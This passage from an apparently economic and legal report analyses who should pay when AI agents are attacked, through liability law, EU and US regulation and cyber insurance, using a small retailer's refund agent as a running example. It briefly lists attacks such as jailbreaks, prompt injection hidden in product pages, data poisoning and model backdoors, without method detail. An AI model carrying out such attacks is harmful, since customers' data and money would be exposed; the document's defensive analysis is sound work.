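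In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, makes a related argument about developers. He argues that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needlessly large. A developer that did the usual testing before releasing a model would therefore probably escape liability if somebody jailbroke the model and used it for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced models as "abnormally dangerous", a category that already carries strict liability for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He considers best practice a poor standard because nobody yet knows how to make such models safe, and the right precaution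 may be to delay the release.

Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses, to cover catastrophes so large that no firm could pay for them afterwards. The method needs many near misses for each catastrophe. With 1,000 per catastrophe, courts could make developers account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten per catastrophe, the limit would be ten times that loss.

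The argument for strict liability is weaker for the retailer. Its refund agent is not especially dangerous, and its most valuable precautions, a daily cap and restricted access to customer data, are settings that a court can check easily. Negligence therefore suits small deployers reasonably well. Strict liability makes more sense for developers and vendors, whose most important decisions are about when to release a product and what to let it do.

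Strict liability gives customers who expect full compensation less reason to be careful. A customer who types a bank password into the retailer's chat window has contributed to the loss, and courts commonly reduce damages in such cases.

### Proving the cause

Under either rule, victims must show that the firm caused their loss. Suppose 4% of people suffer identity fraud in an ordinary year, and the rate among the retailer's customers rises to 6% after a leak. The leak caused a third of these frauds, but no victim can show that theirs was one of them. A court that asks whether the leak was more likely than not the cause would reject every claim. If the rate had risen to 10%, the leak would account for 60% of the frauds, and every claim would succeed, including the 40% that had nothing to do with the retailer. Awarding each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the leak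 caused it would give the retailer the right incentive in both cases, but courts seldom do this.

Attacks on models make a victim's case even harder to prove. A model may answer the same jailbreak differently each time, so a victim may not be able to reproduce what happened. After a poisoning attack, the proof may lie in training data that only the developer holds. The best record of a prompt injection is usually the deployer's own log, so a firm that keeps poor logs is harder to sue.

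Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that liability cannot realistically cover losses at the end of a long chain of causes. An example would be a loss at another firm whose agent obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in the retailer's product pages months earlier.

### Who should pay, the developer or the deployer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in a vendor's customer-service agent gives each of 500 client shops a 1% chance a year of causing $500,000 of losses. The expected loss is $5,000 a year per shop, or $2.5 million in total. The vendor could fix the flaw for $200,000, while each shop could work around it for $3,000. If the shops are liable, they will spend $1.5 million in total on workarounds. If the vendor is liable, it will spend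 $200,000, which it can recover by charging each shop $400 more. The shops are unlikely to pay jointly for the repair, for the same reason that none would pay for a shared test.

The position is reversed for access to customer data. Only the retailer knows which orders its agent needs to see, and blocking access to the rest may take only an afternoon.

| Attack | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Reason |
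|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data, or a backdoor in the model | Developer | Only the developer controls the data and the training |
| False entries in the retailer's help pages | Deployer | Staff can read the pages and limit who edits them |
| Jailbreak that extracts dangerous advice | Developer | One filter protects strangers from every deployer's agent |
| Customer talks the agent into an undeserved refund | Deployer | A refund cap and a check against the order database limit the loss |
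| Prompt injection that leaks customer data | Both | The developer can make the model more resistant, and the deployer can limit what it can reach |
| Attack through a plug-in | Whoever connected it, often the vendor | That firm chose the plug-in and its permissions |

Prompt injection is the difficult case, because the developer's and the retailer's precautions both matter. If the developer paid for every leak, the retailer would have little reason to restrict the agent's access. If the retailer paid instead, the developer would gain from making its model more resistant only as far as customers noticed and paid for it. Dividing the damages by fault preserves both incentives, but it lengthens the trial, because the court has to judge the care taken by two firms instead of one.

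This division also fails when victims would struggle to collect damages from the developer. Weil notes that a judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer without assets in the victim's country. A deployer that runs a foreign open model may then be the only firm worth suing, so it should budget for integrity assurance as though it had made the model.

### What contracts do now

Contracts divide the losses differently. Under their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but capped most other liability at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays its vendor $6,000 a year under a similar cap, it could recover at most 1.2% of a $500,000 loss, even if the loss came from a backdoor it had no way to find.

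There is a reasonable argument for capping a developer's liability. The deployer decides how much is at stake, and the developer cannot see whether a customer has connected the model to a quiz or to a payment system. A developer with unlimited liability would have to charge every customer for the risks of the most reckless. But the cap also applies to losses from causes that only the developer can control, and a small retailer has no bargaining power to change it.

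Firms also use terms and warnings to pass losses on to customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

### The law in the European Union

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Several of its provisions bear directly on attacks:

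- A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability where a defect also contributed, so a vendor cannot escape by blaming the attacker.
- Courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective.
- A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that it holds. It must also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.
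- No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

These rules make claims much easier to prove, though a firm that never kept logs has no logs to disclose. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence might excuse a vendor for a well-hidden backdoor, but probably not for a vulnerability to prompt injection, which the industry knows about.

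The retailer's vendor is a manufacturer under these rules. The retailer becomes one too if it develops an agent for its own use or presents a bought one as its own product, but not if it simply uses the vendor's agent. ActuIA stresses that a firm selling an agent under its own brand is in the same position as the firm that built it. Substantially modifying an agent also makes the retailer a manufacturer. Connecting a question-answering bot to the retailer's payment system might count as a substantial modification if the vendor had never allowed for this.

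The directive matters less to the retailer than its breadth suggests, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A customer injured by following dangerous advice from a jailbroken agent could claim against the vendor, but a customer whose address leaks generally could not, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data. That customer would have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to compensation from firms that break its rules, including its security rule. Most of the $350,000 of losses to other people in the retailer's example comes from leaks, so the GDPR affects its budget more than the new directive does.

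A business that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree in the contract not to reclaim damages from that firm. This limited relief helps small software makers but not small deployers.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of the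 Socialists, Brando Benifei, about the gap the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

The AI Act regulates conduct instead of awarding damages. Its robustness duty (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and deceptive inputs where appropriate. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Refund agents are not on the high-risk list. The retailer's main duty as an employer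 is to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before the same regulation softened this duty, it was to ensure that understanding.

Even for high-risk systems, "appropriate" robustness is still vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions. Technical standards should eventually fill in the detail, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is whichever is lower. If the retailer ran a high-risk system, its maximum fine would be $150,000, which is 3% of its $5 million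 in sales.

### The law in the United States

American deployers mostly face ordinary negligence law, which varies by state. The main federal measure is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the commission has used for two decades against firms with poor data security. Only the commission can enforce section 5, so victims cannot sue under it.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They could still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

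Other states have added defences. Ohio's 2018 data protection law protects a business from negligence claims over a data breach if its security programme follows a recognised framework. A 2025 Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a breach if they kept a security programme suited to their size. A firm with 20 to 99 staff, such as the retailer, needs only a basic set of controls to qualify. Victims can still claim compensation for their actual losses. Under safe harbours of this kind, a small firm can know in advance when it has done enough, which is rarely possible under negligence law. However, a firm has little legal reason to go beyond the framework, and general security frameworks may not require any protection against prompt injection.

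Colorado's SB 26-189 shows how a state might divide responsibility between developers and deployers, though it concerns discrimination, not attacks. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When an AI system influences an unlawfully discriminatory decision, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that neither will have to pay the other's share, and that developers will not be liable for uses they did not intend. Another firm's summary, Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, quotes a clause that voids any contract shifting the cost of a firm's own discriminatory acts to its business partner. A similar clause for security failures would stop developers using contracts to pass the cost of backdoors to deployers.

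In other respects Colorado has retreated. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the final law drops the earlier duty on developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The act creates no new private right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give firms 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. The act covers decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care, so a shop's refund agent falls outside it. The US Chamber of Commerce still wants more time. On its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has promised only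 to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

California also passed two laws in September 2026 on outside checks of AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. A deployer could eventually use an independent verifier's findings as evidence of reasonable care.

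### Whether legal exposure changes behaviour

The closest evidence comes from breach-notification laws, which require a firm to tell people when it has lost their data. These laws expose the firm to lawsuits and angry customers, though they do not award damages themselves. California's took effect in 2003 and the other states followed at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

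*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In the retailer example, a 6.1% cut in other people's expected loss would be worth about $1,100 a year, whereas moving to the socially best budget would cut that loss by 45%. The estimate is an imperfect measure of security because many victims never complain, and part of the fall could come from customers who froze their accounts after receiving a notice. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) used data from 2005 to 2017 and also found only a slight reduction.

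Shifting the loss seems to have had a larger effect. In October 2015 the US card networks made shops liable for counterfeit-card fraud if they had not installed terminals that read chips. Visa reported that the number of US locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3.1 million by December 2018, and that counterfeit fraud fell by 76% at shops that had upgraded. Visa had no comparison group, and some shops would have upgraded anyway. Criminals also moved to online purchases, where chips do not help. But the rule made clear exactly which purchase would end a shop's liability.

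Critics reply that liability usually leads firms to spend more on lawyers than on security. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. The firm then learns less from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff have since raised similar doubts about AI liability.

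Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) describes how American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could generally put the burden of proof on the customer. The British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because they had less reason to spend the money well. This is only an anecdote about two countries, but it suggests that liability can improve the quality of security spending as well as the amount.

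The tolerable legal cost depends on the size of the losses to others. The table compares the yearly benefit of better care with the damages the retailer would expect to pay, assuming that it is strictly liable and that every victim claims.

| Loss to others per $1 of the retailer's loss | Yearly benefit of full liability before legal costs | Expected damages a year | Legal costs per $1 of damages that would cancel the benefit |
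|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $152 | $2,038 | $0.07 |
| $2.33 | $5,282 | $9,899 | $0.53 |
| $10.00 | $41,571 | $23,355 | $1.78 |

If the retailer's agent can see only one customer's order at a time, the legal costs of liability would almost certainly exceed the value of the extra care it prompts. But if the agent can search the whole customer database, that extra care could be worth substantial legal costs. A clear negligence standard would reduce those costs, since customers have little reason to sue a retailer that has plainly met it.

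## Whether insurers make the firms they insure safer

A retailer insured against losses from attacks, including damages it owes its customers, has less reason to prevent those losses. Economists call the resulting drop in care moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging careless clients more or refusing to cover them, but only if it can tell which clients are careless.

### What a flat premium does to the retailer's budget

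Suppose the retailer is strictly liable, so a successful attack costs it $150,000 in its own losses and $350,000 in damages, or $500,000 in total. It buys $500,000 of cover with a $10,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the retailer pays itself. The premium is flat, meaning it does not depend on what the retailer spends on safeguards.

Without insurance, the retailer would spend $12,142 a year on defence. With insurance, it stands to lose only $10,000. At a 20% chance of a successful attack, its expected loss is $2,000 a year, which is too little to make any defence worth buying, so it spends nothing. The insurer then expects to pay 20% of $490,000, or $98,000 a year. If the insurer instead requires the retailer to spend $12,142 as a condition of cover, and verifies that it does, the chance of a successful attack falls to 2.8% and the expected payout to about $13,900.

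| Arrangement | Spending a year | Chance of a successful attack | Insurer's expected payout | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat premium, $10,000 deductible | $0 | 20% | $98,000 | $100,000 |
| Flat premium, $50,000 deductible | $2,472 | 8.9% | $40,249 | $47,193 |
| Flat premium, $100,000 deductible | $4,325 | 6.3% | $25,298 | $35,947 |
| Verified spending, $10,000 deductible | $12,142 | 2.8% | $13,859 | $26,284 |
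| No insurance | $12,142 | 2.8% | $0 | $26,284 |

Insurance without conditions can be worse than having no liability. It brings the total cost to $100,000 a year, more than three times the $31,566 when the retailer is uninsured and owes its customers nothing. A larger deductible restores some care without any checking, but it leaves the retailer with much of the risk it wanted to insure. Verification restores all the care and would be worth paying for at any price up to about $73,700 a year.

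Real policies leave more of the loss with the client, which weakens moral hazard. Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. If the retailer's insurer paid 28% of every loss, the retailer would still have $360,000 at stake and would spend $10,000 a year on integrity assurance.

### The case that insurers reduce harm

Cristian Trout, that study's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Trout's own research on insurance predates the job, and the company did not fund it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout argues that firms without insurance also often take too little care, because they could not pay the damages they might owe, underestimate the risk of rare disasters, or expect the government to rescue them. Insurance adds moral hazard,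 but it also brings in a company that loses money when its clients have accidents. It reduces harm overall if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

In the retailer's table, the insurer at best brings the retailer back to the care it would have taken uninsured. The insurer could make the retailer safer than that only if the retailer would have spent too little without insurance, for instance because it could not pay $350,000.

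An insurer may also pay for precautions that benefit many clients. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of fireproofing, which also protects the neighbours' houses. One homeowner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to. Similarly, an insurer that covered every shop using the same agent would have reason to buy the shared test that none of the shops would pay for alone.

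Some of the best evidence for this view comes from petrol stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), cited by Trout, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. During that time one US state closed its public fund for clean-up costs, and station owners had to buy private insurance at prices that depended on their risk. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Many stations are small firms, so the result suggests that insurers can influence small clients when the risk is easy to see. But an insurer can learn a tank's age and construction from a form, and unlike an AI agent's behaviour, these don't change without anybody noticing.

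### The case that they will not

Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the history of cyber insurance (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025). They recall that in 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow. The department hoped insurers would use their claims records to learn which safeguards worked, then give discounts to firms that adopted them. The market grew, but most insurers based premiums on clients' revenue and industry. This was enough to keep the insurers solvent, but clients learned that better security would not lower their premiums.

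Schwarcz and Wolff trace this to a lack of information. Firms did not report most incidents, and attackers changed their methods faster than insurers could collect data. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which can show that a firm uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but not that it forgot to switch this on for some old accounts. Better assessments cost money and annoy customers, and many insurers kept their questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Even insurers' claims files may not show which safeguards a firm had, because lawyers sometimes keep this out of the record.

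They expect AI to be harder still, because its risks are more varied and experts agree less about which safeguards work. They would rather have regulators require audits and incident reports than wait for insurers to do so.

Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price each firm's risk, but gives two reasons why they could still help. An insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover without working out how large a discount it deserves. And a premium that rises with the scale of a firm's AI use discourages excessive use, even if it doesn't depend on how careful the firm is.

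The second reason has a drawback, because flat pricing discourages careful uses as well as careless ones. In the retailer example, suppose the agent saves a shop $60,000 a year. Under the verified policy, the agent's risks and safeguards cost $26,284, so the shop keeps it. Under the flat policy they cost $100,000, so the shop drops an agent that would have been worth having with proper care.

The two sides disagree less about firms like the retailer. Trout concludes that insurers work much harder to reduce losses at large companies than at small ones, because a visit or an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, and the retailer's limit is $500,000. Trout's main proposal also concerns developers, who would insure each other against catastrophes through a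 jointly owned insurer. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, likewise wants compulsory insurance for developers, so that whoever assesses their risks has money at stake.

### What cyber insurers charged and checked

US insurers must file many of their pricing schemes with state regulators, which makes it possible to see whether safeguards lower the price. An earlier analysis of such filings, cited by Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019) in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, found that prices depended on industry, revenue, past claims and security controls. Panda and colleagues downloaded every cyber filing in California and discarded policies whose price was not based on revenue, industry and controls, which left 26 schemes. Discounts for good security reached 25% of the premium, but underwriters (who decide whether and on what terms to cover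 a client) set them case by case.

Discounts therefore existed, which qualifies Schwarcz and Wolff's account, but they may have been too small to change much. One scheme charged an information company with $40 million in revenue $3,630 for $1 million of cover against data breaches. The largest discount, 25%, would save the company $908. Panda and colleagues use an estimate that a firewall costs $2,960 and reduces losses by 80%, so the discount would pay for less than a third of the firewall. With their figures of a 1.5% annual chance of a $170,000 loss, the firewall would save the insurer an average of $2,040 a year, and the insurer would pass on less than half of that.

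Few insurers checked what clients told them. Of nine UK underwriters whom Panda and colleagues interviewed, eight used forms that the applicant filled in and seven telephoned the applicant. Three used external audits and only one used on-site audits. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), an interview-based study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that insurance had improved security less than its supporters hoped.

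An insurer can instead wait until a client claims, investigate, and refuse to pay if the client lied about its safeguards. Panda and colleagues model this as a game in which the insurer spends a on each audit and loses l on each claim it pays. If the share of honest clients is above (l − a)/l, audits cost more than they recover, so the insurer never audits and every client takes the discount for having safeguards. With a loss of $170,000, this threshold is 97% when an audit costs $5,000 and 41% when it costs $100,000. Below the threshold, the insurer should audit claims at random, often enough to make lying unprofitable. If clients care only about their average costs, the share of claims it must audit is the discount divided by the expected loss, here $908 / $2,550, or 36%.

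The same reasoning applies to the retailer's verified policy. If the insurer investigated one claim in four and refused to pay whenever the retailer had spent less than it promised, keeping the promise would be the retailer's cheapest choice. Auditing claims would also be affordable for small policies. At Coalition's claim rate of 1.54% a year, a $5,000 audit of every claim would cost about $77 per policyholder a year. Auditing every policyholder in advance would cost $5,000 each, nearly three times what Coalition pays out per policyholder.

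But the threat of refusing to pay deters lying only in a firm that could bear the loss. A shop that would close whether or not the insurer paid risks little by lying, and when the insurer refuses to pay, the shop's customers lose their compensation too.

In 2019 Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer that had refused a cyber claim on these grounds, and inferred that most insurers never audited. Such challenges by insurers have since become more visible. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the firm had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

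### Ransomware and the controls that followed

Insurers became stricter after ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, caused an unexpected and sharp rise in claims in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled the premiums of many clients. They also came to agree on requiring some controls, notably multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder.

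Trout treats the ransomware losses as an effect of the pandemic, which few people foresaw. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims for the year came to only 32.4% of US cyber premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff think the ransomware losses exposed how little insurers knew. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because losses began rising in 2019, before it started.

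Trout and colleagues offer another explanation, that competition for customers kept insurers from demanding stricter security. They suggest that multi-factor authentication would have spread sooner if reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had insisted on minimum standards. Schwarcz and Wolff give a similar account of why competition weakens assessments.

It is hard to tell how much the new controls helped, because insurers raised prices at the same time, and higher premiums reduce claims as a share of premiums even if nobody becomes safer. Trout and colleagues instead compare insurers with one another. Between 2019 and 2020, the gap in that share between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They think careful selection of clients, required controls and advice explain much of the gap. But selection lowers an insurer's own claims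 without making any firm safer, since the rejected firms carry on as before or buy from a competitor.

They also cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have helped, but firms that take security seriously may also be more likely to buy it.

### Comparing firms with and without a control

Claims records allow a more direct comparison between firms with different security practices. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that had not hardened their systems, for example by enforcing secure settings automatically, were nearly six times as likely to suffer an incident as firms that had. Firms without multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times as likely to suffer one as firms with it. The insurer Coalition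 reported in 2024 that policyholders with a certain type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to claim. The UK government says organisations with the controls required for its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92% fewer claims.

All three organisations have an interest in the result. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advice, Coalition sells cover together with security monitoring, and the UK government promotes the certificate. Selection is a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 careful firms each have a 2% chance of a claim, 100 careless firms each have a 10% chance, and 90 of the careful firms and 10 of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect. The certified firms would have a claim rate of 2.8% and the rest 9.2%, so certified firms would make 70% fewer claims.

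A US study of car insurance separated the two effects. According to Trout, it found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring by their insurer in return for a possible discount, and that they then became 30% safer. A similar study of refund agents would follow shops before and after they adopted a cap or a filter, and compare them with shops that adopted neither.

### Pricing an agent by testing it

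An insurer can observe an AI agent more directly than a company's whole computer network, because it can attack a copy of the agent and count the failures. Trout considers this cheap compared with gathering evidence about earlier new technologies such as nuclear power. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that turns the results into a price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

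Severity is the cost of a failure, which testers can estimate by finding the worst thing they can make the agent do. Probability is the chance of failure per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The adjustments reflect the agent's design, the client's industry and the risk that many clients fail at the same time.

The retailer's agent handles 12,000 refunds a year. If one in 60,000 leads to an insured loss of $490,000, the expected annual payout is $98,000, and with a 20% profit margin the premium is $122,500. If tests show that the retailer's safeguards cut that rate to a seventh, the premium falls to $17,500. The discount is several times what the safeguards cost, and the insurer can offer it without knowing what the retailer spent.

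The calculation's accuracy depends on how well the tests predict losses. A test measures how often chosen attacks succeed, but a claim also depends on who attacks, how often, and what they take. Xu and colleagues' risk score was a plausible measure, yet it predicted failures only weakly. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers still have to learn which tests predict losses.

Test results also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. The retailer's vendor might also change the model the week after the test. Four tests a year at $4,000 each would cost $16,000, more than the expected payout on the retailer's verified policy. Automated tests at a few hundred dollars each would be affordable, as would a single shared test of the vendor's product for all its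 clients, but neither would reveal that a particular shop had removed its refund cap.

Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to get data from model providers, such as how much a client uses the model and whether its content filters are on. Cyber insurers already get similar data from cloud companies, which has made small policies cheaper to write. For now, insurers usually cannot see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

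### When many shops fail at once

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent, because good and bad luck then cancel out. An insurer covering 1,000 shops like the retailer under the verified policy would expect about 28 claims a year, costing $13.9 million. In the worst year in a hundred, it would pay only about $20 million.

But Trout and colleagues report that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. Suppose each supplies 270 of the 1,000 shops, and each provider's model has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers succeed at all 270. The insurer's average payout rises by only $4 million a year, but in a year with such a flaw it must pay an extra $132 million, more than nine times its usual annual payout. This is a correlated loss, in which one failure affects many insured firms at once.

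If the investors who put up that money want 10% a year for the risk, the break-even premium per shop rises from about $14,500 to about $31,000. The retailer can do little to reduce most of that increase by testing its agent, because the flaw is in the provider's model. But it can reduce the increase by limiting what the agent may refund and which records it can see, since those limits reduce the loss whatever caused the failure. An insurer worried about correlated losses should therefore reward limits more than filters.

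The danger also exists one step closer to the retailer, in the products used to build agents. Researchers found a weakness that affected every agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for customer-service agents, and could expose customer data. Trout and colleagues give reasons why such flaws have not yet caused a major loss: providers run several different models, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and software companies replace faulty parts quickly. A backup model helps when the main model stops working, but it can't undo a leak of customer data.

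Insurers currently deal with correlated losses mainly by excluding failures of the providers' models or keeping coverage limits low. Those exclusions also give insurers less reason to press providers for better models.

### What AI policies reward so far

A few insurers have begun to tie cover to tests. Armilla, a start-up that sells through Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to offer cover that depends on its assessment of the client's model. It gave the example of a claim for a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Munich Re has sold similar performance guarantees for years. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price such narrow guarantees, but these guarantees mostly cover ordinary errors, which are easier to predict than attacks.

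AIUC-1, the standard that Trout's employer maintains, comes closer to what the retailer would need. An agent earns the certificate only if it reaches set scores in tests, which testers repeat every quarter. ISO 42001, a more general international standard, requires firms to test reliability but sets no scores, so an insurer that relies on it learns that a client tests its agent but not how well the agent did. Three of the authors who make this comparison, including Trout, work for the company that sells AIUC-1. No published claims record yet shows that certified agents cause fewer losses.

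Many underwriters may not be checking closely how their clients manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their clients managed it adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The survey questions differed, so the results do not prove that the underwriters are wrong.

Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for stronger safeguards, citing precedents of up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance. However, no insurer appears to have published what it charges two similar firms for AI cover when only one has a given safeguard. Regulatory filings could eventually show this, as they did for cyber insurance, but US insurers that specialise in unusual risks are generally exempt from filing their prices, and much of the early AI cover is likely to come from them.

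## Whether small deployers should have to carry insurance

An insurer can reward a careful retailer only if the retailer buys a policy, and many small firms have little reason to buy one. A court can order a firm to pay $350,000 in damages but can't collect more than the firm owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. The threat of a lawsuit does less to make such a firm careful, and liability insurance mostly protects the people the firm harms.

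### A retailer with $200,000

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as though it equalled its assets. Suppose the retailer owns $200,000 and a successful attack still does $500,000 of damage, $150,000 to the retailer and $350,000 to other people. Under strict liability, the most it can lose is $200,000, so that figure replaces L in the budget formula:

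z = (√(0.0005 × 0.2 × 200,000) − 1) / 0.0005 = (4.472 − 1) / 0.0005 = $6,944

That is far below the $12,142 that would be best for everyone. After a successful attack, the retailer's own loss would use up $150,000 of its assets, leaving $50,000 for its customers to share.

Under negligence, the retailer compares two plans:

- If it meets the $12,142 standard, its total cost is still $16,385, including its own remaining expected loss.
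- If it ignores the standard, it spends $6,944 and has a 4.47% chance of losing all $200,000, an expected loss of $8,944. The total is $15,889.

Ignoring the standard is $496 cheaper for the retailer. For a firm with assets of A, ignoring it costs (2√(0.0001A) − 1)/0.0005, which reaches $16,385, the cost of complying, when A is about $211,000. The retailer would therefore comply if it had slightly more assets.

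| Assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence | Total cost to everyone under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | $2,472 | $2,472 | $47,193 |
| $100,000 | $4,325 | $4,325 | $35,947 |
| $200,000 | $6,944 | $6,944 | $29,305 |
| $300,000 | $8,954 | $12,142 | $27,212 |
| $500,000 | $12,142 | $12,142 | $26,284 |

Liability rules do not affect how much care a firm with less than $150,000 takes, because its own loss would ruin it even if it owed its customers nothing.

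Negligence does better than strict liability in the middle of the table because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability entirely. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper with almost the same title as Shavell's, qualifies this result. Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. If care costs money, a firm facing ruin pays for it partly with money a court would otherwise take, which makes care cheaper under strict liability. The difference is tiny for the retailer. It would spend $6,989 instead of $6,944, and the asset level at which it starts to meet a negligence standard would rise to about $219,000.

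Shavell also points out that judgment-proof firms take on too many risky activities. A shop with $20,000 of assets would expect its agent's risks and safeguards to cost it $3,657 a year, so it would run an agent that saved it $5,000, even though that agent would cost everyone together about $71,500.

### Whether compulsory cover makes a firm more careful

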